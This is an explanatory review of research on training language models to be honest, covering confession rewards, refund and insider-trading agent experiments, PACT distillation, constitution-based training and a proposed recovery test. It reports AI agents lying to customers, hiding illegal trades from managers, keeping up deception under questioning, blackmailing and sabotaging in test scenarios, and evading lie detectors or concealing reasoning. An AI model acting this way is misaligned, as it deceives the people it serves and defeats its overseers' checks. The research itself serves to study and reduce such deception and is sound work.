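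OpenAI has tried rewarding honesty about an answer separately from the answer. After answering, the model writes a confession about whether it followed its instructions, and training rewards the confession only for honesty. Suppose a hidden shortcut raises the answer's reward by 1. If the model lost that reward by confessing, it would do better to hide the shortcut. If it instead keeps that reward and gets a separate 0.2 for an accurate confession, it does best by taking the shortcut and confessing to it. So the model can confess honestly and still give a dishonest answer. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its model often confessed to faults it had left out of its answers, and that training improved these confessions modestly.

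Training a model against a lie detector can produce either honesty or a model that evades the detector.

### Honest examples to copy

A model that wrongly denies a customer a refund may be lying or may have misread the policy. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* separates the two by first asking the model, with no customer present, what the customer is entitled to. The model then plays a service agent with a private incentive to save the company money. The study counts lies only when the model had recognised a valid claim.

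The researchers trained models on conversations that ended either as the company preferred or with the customer getting what they were due. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate the selected conversations, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer them to others. The table shows how often each model lied in new cases, with changes calculated from unrounded rates.

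| Model | Training | Lied | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 51% | |
| | For the company, SFT | 52% | +1 (−8 to +9) |
| | For the company, DPO | 50% | 0 (−8 to +8) |
| | For the customer, SFT | 40% | −11 (−18 to −3) |
| | For the customer, DPO | 45% | −5 (−14 to +2) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 21% | |
| | For the company, SFT | 23% | +2 (−15 to +18) |
| | For the company, DPO | 25% | +3 (−15 to +23) |
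| | For the customer, SFT | 18% | −3 (−19 to +14) |
| | For the customer, DPO | 17% | −4 (−20 to +12) |

Qwen's rates moved in the expected directions, but the intervals for all four changes include zero, so none is good evidence of a shift. The researchers would need about 2,700 independent conversations before training and another 2,700 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 21% to 18%.

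The only clear change is that Llama lied less after SFT for the customer. Training for the company did not clearly make it lie more. Unequal amounts of training material would explain this difference more simply than a pull towards honesty. Before training, 49% of Llama's conversations ended with the customer getting what they were due, and only 10% ended as the company preferred.

Choosing examples by outcome also worked better than choosing them by honesty. SFT on conversations that a judge model had labelled free of lies changed Llama's rate of lying only from 47% to 45%, well within the margin of error. About 70% of conversations passed this filter, so filtering may have changed the training data too little to have much effect. Choosing by outcome may also have worked better because an agent that grants a refund has less to lie about.

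The new cases came from the same eight areas of customer service as the training conversations. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested honest examples on a task that was not in the training. Agents in a simulated investment firm received a merger tip that they could not legally trade on. In a team of three, one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and the third decided whether to trade and reported to a manager. No prompt told them to use the tip or hide it.

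Before honesty training, teams traded on the tip, concealed this in the report and kept up the deception when questioned directly in 62% of runs, compared with 31% for agents working alone. These figures cover seven open-weight models, four sets of instructions and five levels or kinds of pressure.

Onyame and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on general examples of honesty, in which a model discloses a harmful instruction or admits to having been dishonest. They then used a method called PACT, in which the smallest model of each family, already fine-tuned for honesty, acts as a teacher. The student writes its own reply, and at each step training reduces the gap between the student's probabilities for the next word, $\pi_S$, and the teacher's, $\pi_T$:

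$$\sum_v \pi_S(v)\,\ln\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}.$$

Suppose the student has falsely claimed to have run a test, and a user asks whether it really did. The student gives "yes" a probability of 80% and "no" 20%, while the teacher gives them 10% and 90%. The sum is 1.36, and it falls to zero as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to continue replies that someone else wrote. PACT also corrects the student after its own dishonest openings, if the teacher is still honest at that point.

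The table gives the share of all runs in which agents kept up the deception when questioned. Teams did worst in the "existential pressure" condition.

| Setting | Before | After honest examples | After PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agents, all conditions | 31% | 16% | 6% |
| Teams, all conditions | 62% | 30% | 15% |
| Teams under existential pressure | 87% | 51% | 28% |

This is stronger evidence of transfer than the refund experiment, because the training data contained no insider trading. PACT reduced persistent deception more than examples alone did for all seven models, whether they worked individually or in teams. With instructions that emphasised ethics, PACT reduced the rate among teams under existential pressure from 80% to 3%. With ruthless instructions, a quarter of teams still kept up the deception across the five kinds of pressure.

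The first stage, however, reduced deception mostly by making teams less likely to trade on the tip, so fewer of them had anything to hide. After training on honest examples, teams traded on the tip in 37% of runs instead of 68%, and submitted a deceptive report in 32% instead of 62%. Among the teams that made the trade, the share that hid the reason fell only from about 91% to 86%.

AI systems can also search for training methods. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude, working as an automated researcher, found methods that closed an average of 85% of the gap between a small model's scores on deception tests and perfect scores. Methods from six experienced human researchers closed 20%, but those researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing the results.

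*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) found that its best method against deception also worked in simulated conversations outside the training benchmarks and on a model 4.5 times larger. The method is therefore reusable, but a developer would still need to know how the resulting model changes in later training.

### Teaching the reasons

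A model that has learned to decline one kind of dishonest act may not do so when the same choice appears in another form. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training whose effects would carry over to new situations. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. These scenarios measure serious misconduct, which includes more than dishonesty.

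| Additional training | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with replies that avoid the misconduct | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with replies that also discuss ethics and values | 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | 19% |

The advice data differed most from the test, because the user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice. It was also by far the smallest dataset. In the final rewrite, Claude revised each reply to fit its constitution, a document from Anthropic that describes how Claude should act and why. The large effect of this step supports the idea that the reasons matter, but the rewrite could also have improved the advice in other ways.

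Training on scenarios like those in the test lowered misconduct on the test but did not reduce it in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did better in a broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on similar scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. This kind of training can therefore remove the bad test results that would warn of a problem while leaving much of the problem in place.

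Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. In one experiment, training on a large set of these texts reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to behave better, which suggests they had done more than memorise it. But their answers about what Claude believed still differed from their answers about what they themselves believed.

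Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of whether such documents affect later learning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, they trained models on documents about the models' intended behaviour before any alignment fine-tuning. Two models that then received identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on.

These results may make training on explanations look more dependable than it is. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey draws on recent experience at Anthropic, where the team has investigated cases of AI systems trying to cover up disallowed actions. Kutasov and colleagues' findings are compatible with this assessment because they come from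 the methods that generalised best among many attempts.

### Would a disturbed model return to honesty?

A model that stays honest in unfamiliar conversations has generalised well, but its honesty may not be an attractor. The conversations do not change its weights, so they do not show what further training would do. To test for an attractor, researchers would have to fine-tune an honest model to be less honest, then see whether training makes it more honest again.

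Such a test could go as follows.

1. Train a model until it is honest, and measure how often it lies on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.
2. Fine-tune copies of it on increasing numbers of dishonest examples.
3. Resume the original training on each copy, and measure its lying at regular intervals.
4. Give the same training to an equally dishonest model that never had the original honesty training.

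If the model returns to honesty only after small disturbances, honesty has a limited basin of attraction. If the comparison model becomes honest just as quickly, the reward explains the recovery, and the earlier training left no extra tendency to return. Researchers could also test whether honesty recovers without a reward aimed at it by replacing the original training in step 3 with ordinary training on unrelated tasks.

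The formula that Shapira and colleagues use for RLHF shows why the disturbance is necessary. If $x$ is the share of lies and honesty earns $\Delta$ more than lying, then the quantity

$$\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

falls by $\Delta$ for each unit of training strength, $\beta$. Suppose a model lies 5% of the time, and dishonest examples raise this to 50%. If $\Delta$ is 0.5, the model is back at 5% after about 5.9 units. If $\Delta$ is zero, it stays at 50%. If lying earns 0.1 more than honesty, the share of lies reaches 64% over the same period. Before the disturbance, these three models would have looked equally honest.

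Even when the reward favours honesty, too little exploration can prevent a model from returning to it. Suppose a heavily disturbed model gives an honest answer once in 10,000 attempts, and training samples 1,000 answers. The chance that none of them is honest, leaving no honest answer to reward, is about 90%. The formula does not account for this problem because it assumes that training works perfectly.

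None of the honesty-training studies above reports a full test of this kind. Kutasov and colleagues continued with reinforcement learning after training on the constitution, and the earlier gains lasted. But this later training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it encouraged much the same behaviour as the constitution. Anthropic says it did not test whether the gains from its automated researchers' methods persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

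Two experiments on other questions come closer to testing whether models return to honesty after a disturbance. Wei and colleagues gave some of their prosecutor models honest examples, whose effect did not withstand an opposing reward, but they did not then remove that reward to see whether the models recovered. Qiu and colleagues used peer-prediction scores to repair a deceptive model. They tried this from only one disturbed state, and the model had not first become honest through the same scores, so their experiment does not map a basin of attraction.

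A full test would also need precise measurements. The intervals for Llama in the refund experiment extend about 8 points in each direction, too wide to distinguish a complete return to honesty from one that stops 5 points short. Lindsey also notes that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Researchers who read only a model's answers and written reasoning could mistake better concealment for a return to honesty.
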